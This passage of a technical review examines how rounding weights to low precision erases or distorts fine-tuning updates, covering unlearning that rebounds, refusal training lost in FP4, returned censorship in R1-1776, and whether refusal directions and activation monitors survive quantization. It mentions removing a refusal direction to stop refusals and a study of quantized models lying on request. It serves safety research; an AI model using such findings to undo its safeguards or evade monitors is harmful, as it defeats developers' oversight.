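In the running example, the INT4 zero cell runs from −0.004 to 0.004, so the range in which weights can move just fits inside it. About 15% of the weights in the group lie in that range. They round to zero before training, and they still do afterwards because they cannot leave the range. Training does not change the other 85%, which include the largest weight, so the rounding step also stays the same. The quantized group is therefore identical before and after training, and ρ is 0. For an update spread over all the weights, the lemma gives an expected ρ of 1.

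At 8 bits, the range in which weights can move covers about 17 codes instead of one. The moving weights cross boundaries between these codes at roughly the rate the lemma predicts, so the update survives. This explains why unlearning can hold at 8 bits and fail at 4, which the update's size relative to the step could not explain alone. Yuan and Yuan's tests on Llama-3.2-1B follow this pattern. After gradient ascent with retain training, the probability of the correct forget-set answer was 4.5% at 16 bits, 5.0% at 8 bits and 34.8% in the FP4 format of bitsandbytes.

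FP4 loses most of such an update but not all of it. In the example, its central cluster reaches 0.0052, so it also contains every weight that can move. These weights can switch only among the cluster's three stored values, −0.0003, 0 and 0.0003. If they are spread evenly over their range, the boundary-based approximation gives a ρ of about 0.08. NF4 has a narrower zero cell, so some of the moving weights can cross its edges and more of the update survives.

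The example only narrowly meets the condition for complete erasure. INT4 rounds weights to zero if their magnitude is less than one fifteenth of the largest weight in their group, so this range reaches 0.0039 only if the largest weight is at least 0.059. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 18% of groups of 64 weights and 25% of groups of 128 met Yuan and Yuan's condition. Many other groups also kept all their codes, because few of their weights changed.

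### Which trainers freeze weights

Yuan and Yuan checked how seven public unlearning repositories store weights. On a single GPU, five of them store weights in bf16 and round to nearest by default. One of the five contains the MUSE trainer that Zhang and colleagues used for their rebound experiments. Running it on the News data left 82.9% of the weights unchanged. Two other repositories share this trainer. Yuan and Yuan did not run them but assume the same result.

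Unlearning with the widely used package open-unlearning left 88% to 92% of weights unchanged in Llama models and 94.8% in Qwen2.5. The package's multi-GPU launch settings keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. Two developers who run the same unlearning method at the same learning rate can therefore get different results after quantization if only one of them uses the multi-GPU settings.

The two trainers for the WMDP benchmark also store weights in bf16 but left only 21.8% and 1.3% of weights unchanged. They train three layers of Zephyr-7B, where 80% of the weights are already below 2⁻⁸. The trainer that left 1.3% unchanged also uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With the other trainer's settings, accuracy on questions about cyberattacks did not rebound after quantization, at 34.0% in 16 bits and 33.4% in FP4. Storing weights in bf16 therefore signals a risk that updates will be erased, but the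 effect depends on the learning rate and on how many weights are close to zero.

Freezing can also stop unlearning from working in the first place. Gradient ascent with retain training on Qwen2.5-1.5B only lowered the probability of the forget-set answers from 91.7% to 68.5%. A developer would notice this failure in a 16-bit test. A model is more dangerous if it passes that test because changes to its smallest weights were enough to suppress the text.

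### Changing only the write-back

To test whether freezing causes the rebound, Yuan and Yuan repeated the MUSE News experiment and changed only how the trainer writes weights back. They used Llama-2-7B, NPO with retain training, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and ten epochs, and ran three random seeds for each setting.

Their main alternative was stochastic rounding, which rounds the exact value at random to one of the two nearest bf16 numbers. The closer a number is, the more likely the trainer is to choose it. If the gap between a weight and the next bf16 number is 0.000122, an update of 0.00001 moves the weight by the whole gap about 8% of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average change is correct. The method takes little compute because a bf16 number is the first 16 bits of a 32-bit number. The trainer adds a random 16-bit integer to the last 16 bits and then drops them.

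The table shows verbatim recall. The "averages" are the running averages of past gradients that Adam uses to compute each step.

| How the trainer stores weights | Weights changed | 16 bits | FP4 | GPTQ, one scale per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, round to nearest | 17.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| bf16, round to nearest, averages in 32 bits | 17.1% | 0.0 | 28.9 | 21.9 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 92.0% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
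| 32 bits | 100% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Original model, for comparison | | 57.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 |
| Retrained model, for comparison | | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 |

Stochastic rounding cut FP4 recall from 30.2 to 0.09. Keeping Adam's averages in 32 bits made almost no difference, because the final write-back to the weights still discards the small steps. When the trainer rounded to nearest, 99% of the weights that changed were at or below 2⁻⁸.

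Unlearning did not succeed in these models, even though the GPTQ score of 19.0 is no higher than the retrained model's. Their privacy leakage score averaged −71, compared with −3.8 for the retrained model, so their training on the articles was still detectable.

After ten epochs, every version had forgotten too much, and privacy leakage at 16 bits was about 110, close to the top of its scale. Text forgotten this thoroughly may be unlikely to return no matter how the trainer stores weights. Yuan and Yuan therefore also stopped training early, at the step where privacy leakage was closest to zero. Training reached that step after about 2.4 epochs with rounding to nearest and about 1.1 with the other two methods. The next table shows how much quantization changed recall in these early-stopped versions.

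| How the trainer stores weights | Recall at 16 bits | Change in FP4 | Change in NF4 | Change with per-channel GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, round to nearest | 9.1 | +24.9 | +5.3 | +11.1 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 10.8 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| 32 bits | 12.7 | +2.1 | +2.8 | −0.1 |

The result for FP4 and GPTQ does not depend on over-forgetting. The result for NF4 is less clear, because about half of the rise also occurs without freezing.

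Yuan and Yuan then trained all the early-stopped bf16 models again and compared pairs whose 16-bit recall differed by at most 0.55 points. Recall in FP4 rose by 25.1 points with rounding to nearest and by 2.2 with stochastic rounding. With three seeds, an exact test that makes no assumption about the distribution of the results cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so the evidence is the size of the gap and its appearance in every seed.

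### Widening the zero cell

If freezing is the cause, recall should jump when the zero cell becomes wide enough to contain every weight that can move. Yuan and Yuan tested this on one unlearned News model by enlarging the INT4 rounding step while keeping the group size at 128 weights. When the cell's typical half-width was 0.92 × 2⁻⁸, verbatim recall was 5.7 and ρ was 0.43. At 1.06 × 2⁻⁸, recall rose to 30.8 and ρ fell to 0.25. Retained knowledge rose slightly, from 40.9 to 43.6, so general damage to the model does not explain the jump.

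The same threshold helps explain the GPTQ result from the earlier section, in which recall rose by 10.1 points with one scale per channel but hardly changed with groups of 64, 128 or 256. The half-width was 1.25 × 2⁻⁸ with one scale per channel and between 0.81 × 2⁻⁸ and 0.96 × 2⁻⁸ with the smaller groups. With stochastic rounding, per-channel GPTQ raised recall by only 2.5 points. The comparison covers one seed and four group sizes, and changing the group size also changes the rounding error. Yuan and Yuan's proof does not apply to GPTQ, which adjusts weights before rounding them.

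As the quantization groups grew, privacy leakage changed much sooner than recall did. It was +26.8 before quantization, +30.0 with groups of 64, −3.1 with groups of 128, −50.6 with groups of 256 and −99.5 with one scale per channel. A developer who measured only recall would have judged groups of 256 to be safe.

The threshold and the rebound both change with the learning rate. Recall in NF4 was between 1 and 2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but reached 38.4 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, where the threshold is 2⁻⁹, low enough for NF4's narrower zero cell to matter. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, recall was 0.9 in FP4 and 0.0 in NF4. A cautiously low learning rate can therefore make unlearning less likely to survive quantization.

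The weights give the most direct evidence of erasure. The table shows ρ for Llama-3.2-1B after NPO on the TOFU benchmark, using one seed.

| Quantizer | Typical zero-cell half-width, relative to 2⁻⁸ | ρ, round to nearest | ρ, stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4, groups of 64 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| INT4, groups of 64 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| INT4, groups of 128 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| INT4, groups of 256 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
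| INT4, groups of 2,048 | 1.17 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

With stochastic rounding, ρ is almost exactly 1, as the lemma predicts. Rounding to nearest erases between 76% and 92% of the update under INT4, and it erases more as the zero cell widens. For gradient ascent with retain training, ρ was as low as 0.009 in groups of 2,048, meaning almost none of the update survived.

### How much depends on the size of the update

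Storing weights in bf16 also makes the update smaller, and larger updates might survive better wherever they fall, so Yuan and Yuan had to separate the two effects. In the early-stopped runs, the update was 25% larger per weight after 32-bit training than after rounding to nearest, and 79% larger after stochastic rounding.

Llama-3.2-1B was trained entirely in 32 bits, with NPO allowed to change only 9.3% of the weights. In one version, these were the weights closest to zero, with magnitudes up to 2⁻⁹. The other versions used the same number of randomly chosen weights or large weights. The table shows the probability of the correct forget-set answer, averaged over three seeds.

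| Weights that could change | Before quantization | FP4 | ρ in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to zero | 13.8% | 40.0% | 0.18 |
| Random | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.00 |
| Large | 16.7% | 15.2% | 1.02 |

The three updates had nearly the same size, so only the position of the changed weights can explain the rebound. The original model scores about 51% in FP4, so the rebound reached most of its possible size. Yuan and Yuan chose a range that lies almost entirely inside FP4's central cluster. The experiment therefore shows that confining an update to small weights is enough to cause rebound, but it does not measure how much of the rebound in ordinary training comes from this.

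Position explained less in the 7-billion-parameter News model. Yuan and Yuan trained it in 32 bits and let only weights up to 2⁻⁸ change. Recall was 18.9 under per-channel GPTQ, about the same as in the frozen runs, but only 8.0 in FP4, compared with about 30. In another test, they kept only the changes to weights above 2⁻⁸, and recall in FP4 still rose from 0.5 to 8.6. Each test used one seed.

A sweep of learning rates on the 1-billion-parameter model also suggests that update size matters. When the learning rate rose from 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, the updates grew and the FP4 rebound fell from 26.3 to 7.4 points. This happened even though 99.7% of the weight changes were still no larger than 2⁻⁸, within the range where rounding can erase them.

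Coarse rounding can also bring text back when nothing is frozen. Two models, one trained with rounding to nearest and the other with stochastic rounding, both had recall of 0.0 at 16 bits. After plain INT4 rounding with one scale per channel, their recall rose to 24.6 and 17.4, respectively. Freezing is a major cause of rebound in FP4 and in per-channel GPTQ, but a developer who removes it still has to test the quantized model.

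### The same loss in refusal training

Yuan and Yuan also ran a smaller experiment on refusals. Unlike the refusal studies in the earlier section, it included the original model at the same precision as a control. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer 400 unsafe requests with a standard refusal and to respond normally to 400 harmless ones. Training ran for 150 steps, again at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The table shows the percentage of 100 new unsafe requests that each model refused, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

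| Model | 16 bits | FP4 | NF4 | MXFP4 | ρ in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 6 | 20 | 22 | 10 | |
| bf16, round to nearest | 99.0 | 48.3 | 96.7 | 85.7 | 0.24 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 1.00 |
| 32 bits | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.99 |

With rounding to nearest, FP4 halved the refusal rate. The rate was still 28 points above the quantized original's, so part of the update survived, consistent with a ρ of 0.24. In NF4, the model still refused 96.7% of requests, but the probability it gave to the standard refusal fell from 91% to 68%, so a test of refusals alone would have missed most of the loss.

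The experiment shows that a trained habit of refusing can disappear in the same way as the effects of unlearning. It is weaker evidence about realistic safety training, because the model had learned a crude rule. Before quantization, it also refused 98% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Fixing the write-back

The standard remedy is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training and convert it to bf16 only at the end. This uses more memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, peak GPU memory was 74.6 GiB with a master copy and 48.1 GiB with stochastic rounding.

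Stochastic rounding saves that memory but adds noise. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its update was 1.7 times as long as the one from 32-bit training and had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with it. Kahan summation instead stores the part lost in each rounding in a second bf16 number and adds it back at the next step. It uses more memory than stochastic rounding, but its update had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the 32-bit one.

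All three remedies let more weights move, so unlearning at the old learning rate changes the model more. For gradient ascent with retain training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching to stochastic rounding cut the probability of the correct retain-set answer from 86% to 26% at 16 bits, and FP4 cut it further to 6%. Yuan and Yuan advise choosing a new learning rate or stopping point when changing the write-back.

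Raising the learning rate without changing the write-back sometimes works. With NPO on the 1-billion-parameter model, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ reduced the FP4 rebound to about one point. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with gradient ascent and retain training, the same rate left 84% of the weights unchanged, and the rebound was 9.5 points. The learning-rate schedule also affects how many weights move. At a constant rate of 1.65 × 10⁻⁵, just above the rate at which the threshold moves to 2⁻⁷, 98% of the weights between 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁷ moved. Almost all of them moved on the first step, when Adam's update is largest. When the rate rose gradually to the same peak, about 99% of the weights in that range never moved.

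A developer can detect freezing by measuring what share of the trained weights changed. Yuan and Yuan suggest treating 40% or less as a warning. This rule correctly sorted 62 of 67 TOFU runs by whether they rebounded, and all 23 runs in a second collection, although many of the runs were closely related.

The training loss can fall even when rounding erases updates, so it cannot replace the count. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied models that control robots and found that the recipes in 9 of 12 public codebases stored weights in bf16 without a master copy. Five of the nine train only small adapters at high learning rates, where steps as large as the learning rate survive. For the model SmolVLA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, adding a 32-bit copy raised task success from 4.3% to 49.3%, although the loss fell during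 training both with and without the copy. Singh also read the source code of SmolVLA's default recipe and judged it safe, then found at run time that it stored 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights in bf16. Checking the precision of the weights in the running trainer is therefore more reliable than reading its configuration.

### Original models that already lie on the grid

Freezing confines the update to weights near zero. Rounding can also erase an update that changes every weight, if the same quantizer had already rounded the original model's weights.

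Some developers release models in FP8. To train such a model further, a developer converts it to bf16, but each weight is still almost exactly an FP8 value multiplied by its block's scale. If the developer later returns to FP8 with the same blocks and scales, every original weight starts at the middle of its rounding interval. The lemma does not apply here because it requires starting positions spread evenly over the interval. An update has to exceed half the gap between adjacent values to change the rounded weight, which is the threshold that Zhang and colleagues assumed for all weights.

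In the running example, FP8 values near 0.02 are 0.0021 apart, so the nearest boundary is about 0.001 away, ten times the size of the update. FP8 values are closer together near zero, so an update of 0.0001 can change weights smaller than about 0.002, which make up 9% of the group. The other 91% round back to their original values, so ρ is about 0.09 instead of 1. Converting to bf16 and back does not change this result, because rounding to bf16 moves a weight by at most about 0.4%, while the nearest FP8 boundary is at least 3% away.

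Rounding erases small updates more completely when the original model was released in 4 bits. If its weights lie on the INT4 grid of the example, each is 0.004 from the nearest rounding boundary. An update of 0.0001 then changes no codes, and training would have to move a weight forty times as far to change its stored value. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume the grid stays the same. A different scale or group size would move the boundaries, and part of the update would survive.

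A developer can check whether the problem applies by quantizing the original model. If its weights barely change, they were already on the quantization grid.

### Delta-Aware Quantization

The experiment by Yu and colleagues on DeepSeek-V3 may be an example. DeepSeek released the model in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted it to bf16 for their style training, then back to FP8. They do not discuss whether the original weights lay on the FP8 grid, so the connection is an inference from their numbers.

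In the paper's own example, training raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and rounding to the nearest integer returns it to 5, erasing the update. The example works because 5.0 is already an integer. If training had raised a weight from 5.3 to 5.6, rounding would have turned 5 into 6 and more than tripled the update. The example therefore describes a model whose original weights lie on the rounding grid, and it does not show that rounding generally favours the original weights.

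Yu and colleagues propose Delta-Aware Quantization, which changes how the quantizer chooses its scales. The usual scale maps the largest weight in a block or channel to the largest FP8 value. The method tries 5 multiples of that scale, then 10 more around the best one, and keeps the scale with the highest score. It needs the original and trained weights but no calibration text. They tested two scores, both of which compare Q(new) − old with the update. One is the share of weights for which the two have the same sign, and the other is their cosine similarity. For comparison, they also ran the search with a conventional goal, minimizing squared rounding error.

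The table shows the style score, which was 0.215 for the original model and 1.709 for the trained model before quantization. Each range in the table covers three searches, which differed in how wide a span of scales they tried.

| How the scale was chosen | One scale per block | One scale per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, no search | 1.081 | 1.323 |
| Smallest squared error | 0.260 to 0.516 | 0.440 to 0.642 |
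| Most matching signs | 1.571 to 1.718 | 1.505 to 1.761 |
| Highest cosine similarity | 1.554 to 1.647 | 1.545 to 1.726 |

Searching for the scale with the smallest error nearly removed the trained style, although the goal was to reproduce the trained weights as closely as possible. This could be because the trained weights are still close to FP8 values on the original scale. Minimizing error would then mean choosing that scale again, which rounds almost every weight back to its original value.

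The reported distances support this reading. Next to each score, the paper lists a distance that is zero for the unquantized trained model, so it presumably measures the rounding error. The search that gave the score of 0.260 cut this distance by 41%, from 48,641 to 28,634, by changing the scales by no more than 11%. For smoothly spread weights, such a small change should hardly affect FP8 rounding error, because the gaps between FP8 values grow in proportion to the weights. The large drop suggests that the weights were clustered around the values of a particular grid.

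The searches for matching signs and cosine similarity would then succeed by choosing scales that don't line up with the original grid. The distances also fit this explanation. They rose to between 66,691 and 93,524 for the sign score, so the quantizer kept the style but introduced more rounding error. General ability fell only slightly in most of these searches. It was 1.438 for the trained model before quantization and between 1.353 and 1.438 after the sign-based searches.

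The evidence comes from one model, one small training set and one 8-bit format. Yu and colleagues did not test INT4 or compare the quantized trained model with the quantized original, which would have shown directly how many weights had returned to their old values. The method may help less with a model released in bf16, whose weights have no earlier FP8 grid to return to.

### The return of censorship in R1-1776

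A public case from 2025 looks like erasure, but its cause is still uncertain. Perplexity AI fine-tuned DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and released the result as R1-1776. Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025).

A program searched for forbidden topics by writing the opening of the model's answer, for example the start of a list of topics the model must avoid, and letting the model continue the list. It then tested each new topic with six requests and counted the topic as refused if the model declined at least half of them. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics with its weights in INT8 and none of them in bf16. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the INT8 model ended its reasoning at once and declined to answer, while the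 bf16 model described the protests and the crackdown.

Perplexity's own service behaved like the 8-bit model. An engineer at the company confirmed to Rager and colleagues that it served a quantized version but had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

In an online discussion of the case, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, one reply suggests that the update was small relative to the rounding step, so quantization undid it. Another adds that quantizing may have partly restored the original model, because DeepSeek trained R1 in FP8. This second suggestion resembles the grid explanation, but it does not fit the model that Rager and colleagues tested, which is a variant of Llama-3.3-70B, not the full R1. INT8 values also do not coincide with FP8 values.

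Weights could freeze during training, but only under unusual conditions. INT8 rounds weights as large as 2⁻⁸ to zero only if the largest weight sharing their scale is about 1. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the threshold falls to 2⁻¹¹, and a largest weight of about 0.12 would be enough. Neither Rager and colleagues nor the discussion gives Perplexity's learning rate or the precision in which it stored weights during training.

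The discussion's opening post proposes instead that the model's new willingness to answer was fragile and rounding error broke it. In that case, the update could still be present in the 8-bit weights. Comparing the INT8 codes of R1-1776 and DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, both of which have open weights, would distinguish between the two explanations.

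## When the update survives but behaviour changes

In the R1-1776 case, rounding may have left Perplexity's update in the weights and still changed the model's answers.

### The four parts of a quantized model

The weights of a quantized updated model are the sum of four parts:

Q(new) = old + ΔW + (Q(old) − old) + (Q(new) − Q(old) − ΔW).

The first bracket is the original model's rounding error, called the shared error below because the quantized original contains exactly the same error. The second bracket is the crossing noise, which is the change that remains after rounding minus the update. In the running example at 4 bits, a weight that keeps its code contributes −0.0001 to this noise, and a weight that crosses a boundary contributes 0.0079. Under the dither lemma, the contributions average to zero. If rounding erases the update, no weight crosses a boundary and the crossing noise equals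 −ΔW.

| Part | Typical size per weight, INT4 | Typical size per weight, INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Update | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Shared error | 0.0023 | 0.00014 |
| Crossing noise | 0.0009 | 0.00019 |

At 4 bits, the shared error is about 23 times the update. The crossing noise partly cancels the shared error, so the updated model's total rounding error is also 0.0023 per weight. These proportions are realistic. The example's rounding error is 11.5% of the weights' length, close to the 10.7% that Varshney (2026) measured for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 4 bits in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*.

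The shared error can change the effect of an update without changing the update itself. An update shifts one of the model's outputs by approximately Σ g × δ, where g is the output's sensitivity to each weight. That sensitivity depends on the other weights and on the inputs from earlier layers. Rounding alters both, so the same δ can have a larger or smaller effect even when ρ is 1.

Most abilities tolerate this error well. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that rounding Qwen3-32B directly to NVFP4 lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 points. According to the paper, the drop is small because the error each layer of the trained network adds tends to oppose the error inherited from earlier layers.

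The size of the rounding error is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with random noise of equal power. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% after rounding and 50.0% with the noise, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model lost about the same accuracy either way. These tests cover broad abilities, and a narrow behaviour added late in training may be less robust.

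### A preference that moved in both directions

Masud and Shefa's panda experiment is the most direct test of whether a model's behaviour can change while its update stays intact. They installed a preference for pandas by subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output that never mentions it. They prompted a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love pandas and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only clean lists of numbers and trained two students, with different random seeds, on 7,500 of them. They also trained two control models on number sequences from a neutral teacher.

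The training used small adapters, which Masud and Shefa merged into the weights before quantization. They asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 ways and recorded the probability that its first word was "panda". Their measure of net strength, R, is the student's probability minus the controls' average, divided by the same difference at 16 bits. For one student in NF4, R is (27.9 − 18.1) / (53.1 − 17.3) = 0.27.

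They also trained two students openly, on replies that mention pandas, and stopped when the preference was about as strong as in the first pair. The table shows the panda probability for both seeds as a percentage, with R in brackets.

| Format | Trained on numbers | Controls | Trained openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53.1 / 55.8 (1.00 / 1.00) | 17.3 | 50.8 / 51.2 (1.00 / 1.00) |
| HQQ, 8 bits | 56.5 / 56.9 (1.10 / 1.03) | 17.1 | 51.6 / 52.1 (1.03 / 1.03) |
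| HQQ, 4 bits | 60.9 / 66.9 (1.23 / 1.30) | 16.9 | 50.0 / 51.6 (0.99 / 1.02) |
| NF4, 4 bits | 27.9 / 29.5 (0.27 / 0.30) | 18.1 | 53.0 / 51.3 (1.04 / 0.98) |

The two 4-bit quantizers worked on the same layers in groups of 64 weights, and the sizes of their errors differed by only about 4%. HQQ kept 99.8% of the update and NF4 kept 99.4%, yet HQQ strengthened the preference and NF4 removed about 70% of it. NF4 erased too little of the update to explain that loss, and erasing any amount of it could not explain why the preference grew stronger under HQQ.

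The size of the crossing noise does not explain the difference either, because the preference changed more under NF4, where the noise was smaller. The crossing noise is the difference between the student's rounding error and the original model's. The cosine between those errors was 0.88 for HQQ and 0.96 for NF4, so the noise was about half the length of the total error under HQQ and 28% under NF4.

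Masud and Shefa also isolated the shared error by quantizing only the output layer to 3 bits. This layer turns the model's final internal state into word scores. Training never changed it, so every student has the same output weights as the original model. The update therefore stayed fully intact, and there was no crossing noise. The students' panda probability still fell to about 42%, while the controls stayed at 17.4%, so an error identical in the students and the original model removed about a third of the preference.

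### Rearranging the errors

Masud and Shefa next rearranged the errors without changing their size. They added HQQ's 4-bit error, this time including the output layer's, to the 16-bit weights in several forms. Each shuffle rearranged the errors within groups of 64 weights. They did the same with the controls, using the controls' own errors.

| Error added | R, trained on numbers | R, trained openly |
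|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.33 / 1.40 | 1.16 / 1.19 |
| Signs reversed | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.93 / 1.11 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.80 / 0.64 |
| Shuffle 3 | 1.52 / 1.58 | 1.02 / 0.92 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.52 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.82 |

Shuffling alone changed the preference to between 0.22 and 1.58 times its original strength, a range that includes the results of both quantizers. The controls changed by less than two points under the two most extreme shuffles, so general drift cannot explain those results. Random noise of the same size in each layer lowered the students' panda probability in all three draws, by 1 to 22 points. A developer therefore can't predict even the direction of the change from the size of the error.

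HQQ reduced uncertainty about the first word, measured by entropy, by 0.22 nats in the students but by at most 0.08 in the original model and the controls, so its effect was not simply a general increase in confidence.

Masud and Shefa also looked for the preference inside the model. They averaged the difference between the student's and the original model's activations at layer 14 to find a direction that training had added. Under both 4-bit HQQ and random noise, this direction had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 with its 16-bit version and kept more than 93% of its strength, even though HQQ raised the preference and the noise lowered it. They do not report the direction for NF4, the quantizer that suppressed the preference most.

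The openly trained preference was much steadier than the preference of students trained on numbers. Its range of R was about a fifth as wide across the quantizers, and 0.55 compared with 1.36 across the rearranged errors. Masud and Shefa call the volatility specific to subliminal training but acknowledge that update size could explain it. The openly trained students stopped after 9 training steps and the others after 342, so the steadier preference came from a smaller update. Making an update larger may therefore not stabilize the behaviour.

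The study covers one model, one harmless preference and one training recipe, with two seeds and four shuffles. It measures only the first word of each answer and does not systematically test general ability. This is enough to prove that behaviour can change while the update survives, but not to estimate how often this happens to safety training.

### Signals of refusal and danger

Refusals would be less of a concern if quantized models still recognized harmful requests and connected that recognition to refusing. Researchers can look for this in a model's activations. A common method subtracts the average activations over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. The difference is called the refusal direction because removing it from the activations makes many models stop refusing.

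Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after quantization. The cosine similarity between the two versions was at least 0.99 under both LLM.int8() and AWQ. Removing the direction from a quantized model still made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it still made the model refuse harmless ones. However, both quantizers ran at 8 bits, where refusal rates rarely change much.

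A high cosine can also reflect noise in the estimate. Varshney gives the cosine to expect between two estimates from separate halves of the same prompts as

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = n × s² / d,

where n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of activation values, and s is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread within each kind. Varshney objects that Chhabra and Khalili do not state n for their cosines. Their set-up describes 128 training prompts of each kind, and carrying Varshney's measured separation over to Llama-2-7B then gives 0.967 to 0.987. Their 0.996 is above that range, so their conclusion for 8 bits looks sound.

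The direction does move at 4 bits. In Varshney's test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, its cosine with the 16-bit direction was 0.9999 at INT8 and 0.965 at INT4. Directions computed from two halves of the prompts within the INT4 model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, and 0.965 falls short of that value by about three times its spread. A cosine of 0.965 is a rotation of about 15 degrees, but Varshney publishes no refusal rates that would show whether it matters.

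Kadadekar found a cosine above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ model, including the Llama 3.2 1B models whose refusals fell by more than 60 points. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, but this was equally true of models that kept their refusals. Neither the cosine nor this ratio could identify the dangerous models. If software or prompt format caused part of the refusal loss, Kadadekar's audit is weaker evidence about rounding, but a high cosine still did not guarantee refusals.

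This may be partly because the direction is an average over a hundred prompts. Averaging largely cancels disturbances that differ from prompt to prompt, but they can still change whether the model refuses a particular request.

Classifiers that read individual prompts face a harder test, and they also hold up well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple classifiers for four tasks, including recognizing harmful requests, on the 16-bit activations of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to quantized versions of the models. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests on 8-bit and 4-bit models, compared with 43% to 54% after further fine-tuning. But AUC measures only how well the scores rank the prompts. In a constructed example, Varshney shifted all the scores equally, which left the AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at a fixed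 threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. A model's own refusal mechanism could be vulnerable to the same kind of shift.

### When signals and answers disagree

*Silent Alarm* measured internal signals and answers in the same models. It estimates which words a model is ready to use just before it starts to answer, then calculates two AUCs. One measures how much more often words about danger or refusal appear for dangerous prompts than for harmless ones, and the other covers words about complying. The table compares 16-bit precision with NF4.

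| Model | AUC, danger words | AUC, compliance words | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.838 → 0.850 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

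*Silent Alarm* concludes that greater willingness to comply is the main vulnerability of quantized models, but its behavioural results do not support this, because harmful answers did not increase in any row. The compliance words are also hard to interpret, since polite refusals use some of them. For the last row, *Silent Alarm* suggests that rounding partly erased the edit that had removed the refusals. The danger signal recovered somewhat, but the model still refused none of the dangerous prompts.

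Research on other traits has also found internal signals that persist when behaviour changes. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) found that directions for sentiment and answer length kept a cosine of at least 0.945 in NF4, while Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) found that quantized models still separated true from false statements internally when they followed a prompt telling them to lie. This is weaker evidence about rounding, because a model that lies on request may only be following instructions.

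### What this implies for refusals

In one experiment, Yuan and Yuan trained very strong refusals openly and without freezing weights, and FP4 preserved both the update and the refusals. This is the best evidence that refusals can be steadier than the panda preference.

The strength of a behaviour before quantization probably affects how much it changes. NF4 cut the average panda probability from about 55% to 29%, a fall of about 1.1 in log-odds. The same fall would reduce a 99% chance of refusing to 97%, but a 60% chance to 34%. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that testers should include requests that the 16-bit model refuses only some of the time.

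None of these studies measured the survival of a realistic safety update, the internal signals and the refusal rate together in the same quantized models. Internal measurements can help explain why a model refuses less often, but they cannot replace a behavioural test.

A developer who finds that refusals have fallen although ρ is close to 1 can use the four parts to narrow down the cause. Adding the unrounded update to the quantized original gives Q(old) + ΔW, a model with the shared error but no crossing noise. This model must be stored in 32-bit precision, because bf16 would round away much of the update. If it also refuses too little, the shared error is enough to cause the drop in refusals. If its refusals return to the level of the 16-bit model, the crossing noise is responsible.

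## How many bits an update needs

The test model Q(old) + ΔW keeps the whole update but takes 32 bits per weight, which defeats the purpose of quantizing. Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the fewest bits needed to store the weights with a given accuracy. The rate, R, is the average number of bits per weight, and the distortion, D, is the mean squared error of the stored weights. For each rate, the theory gives the smallest distortion that any code could achieve, however complicated.

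### The smallest possible error

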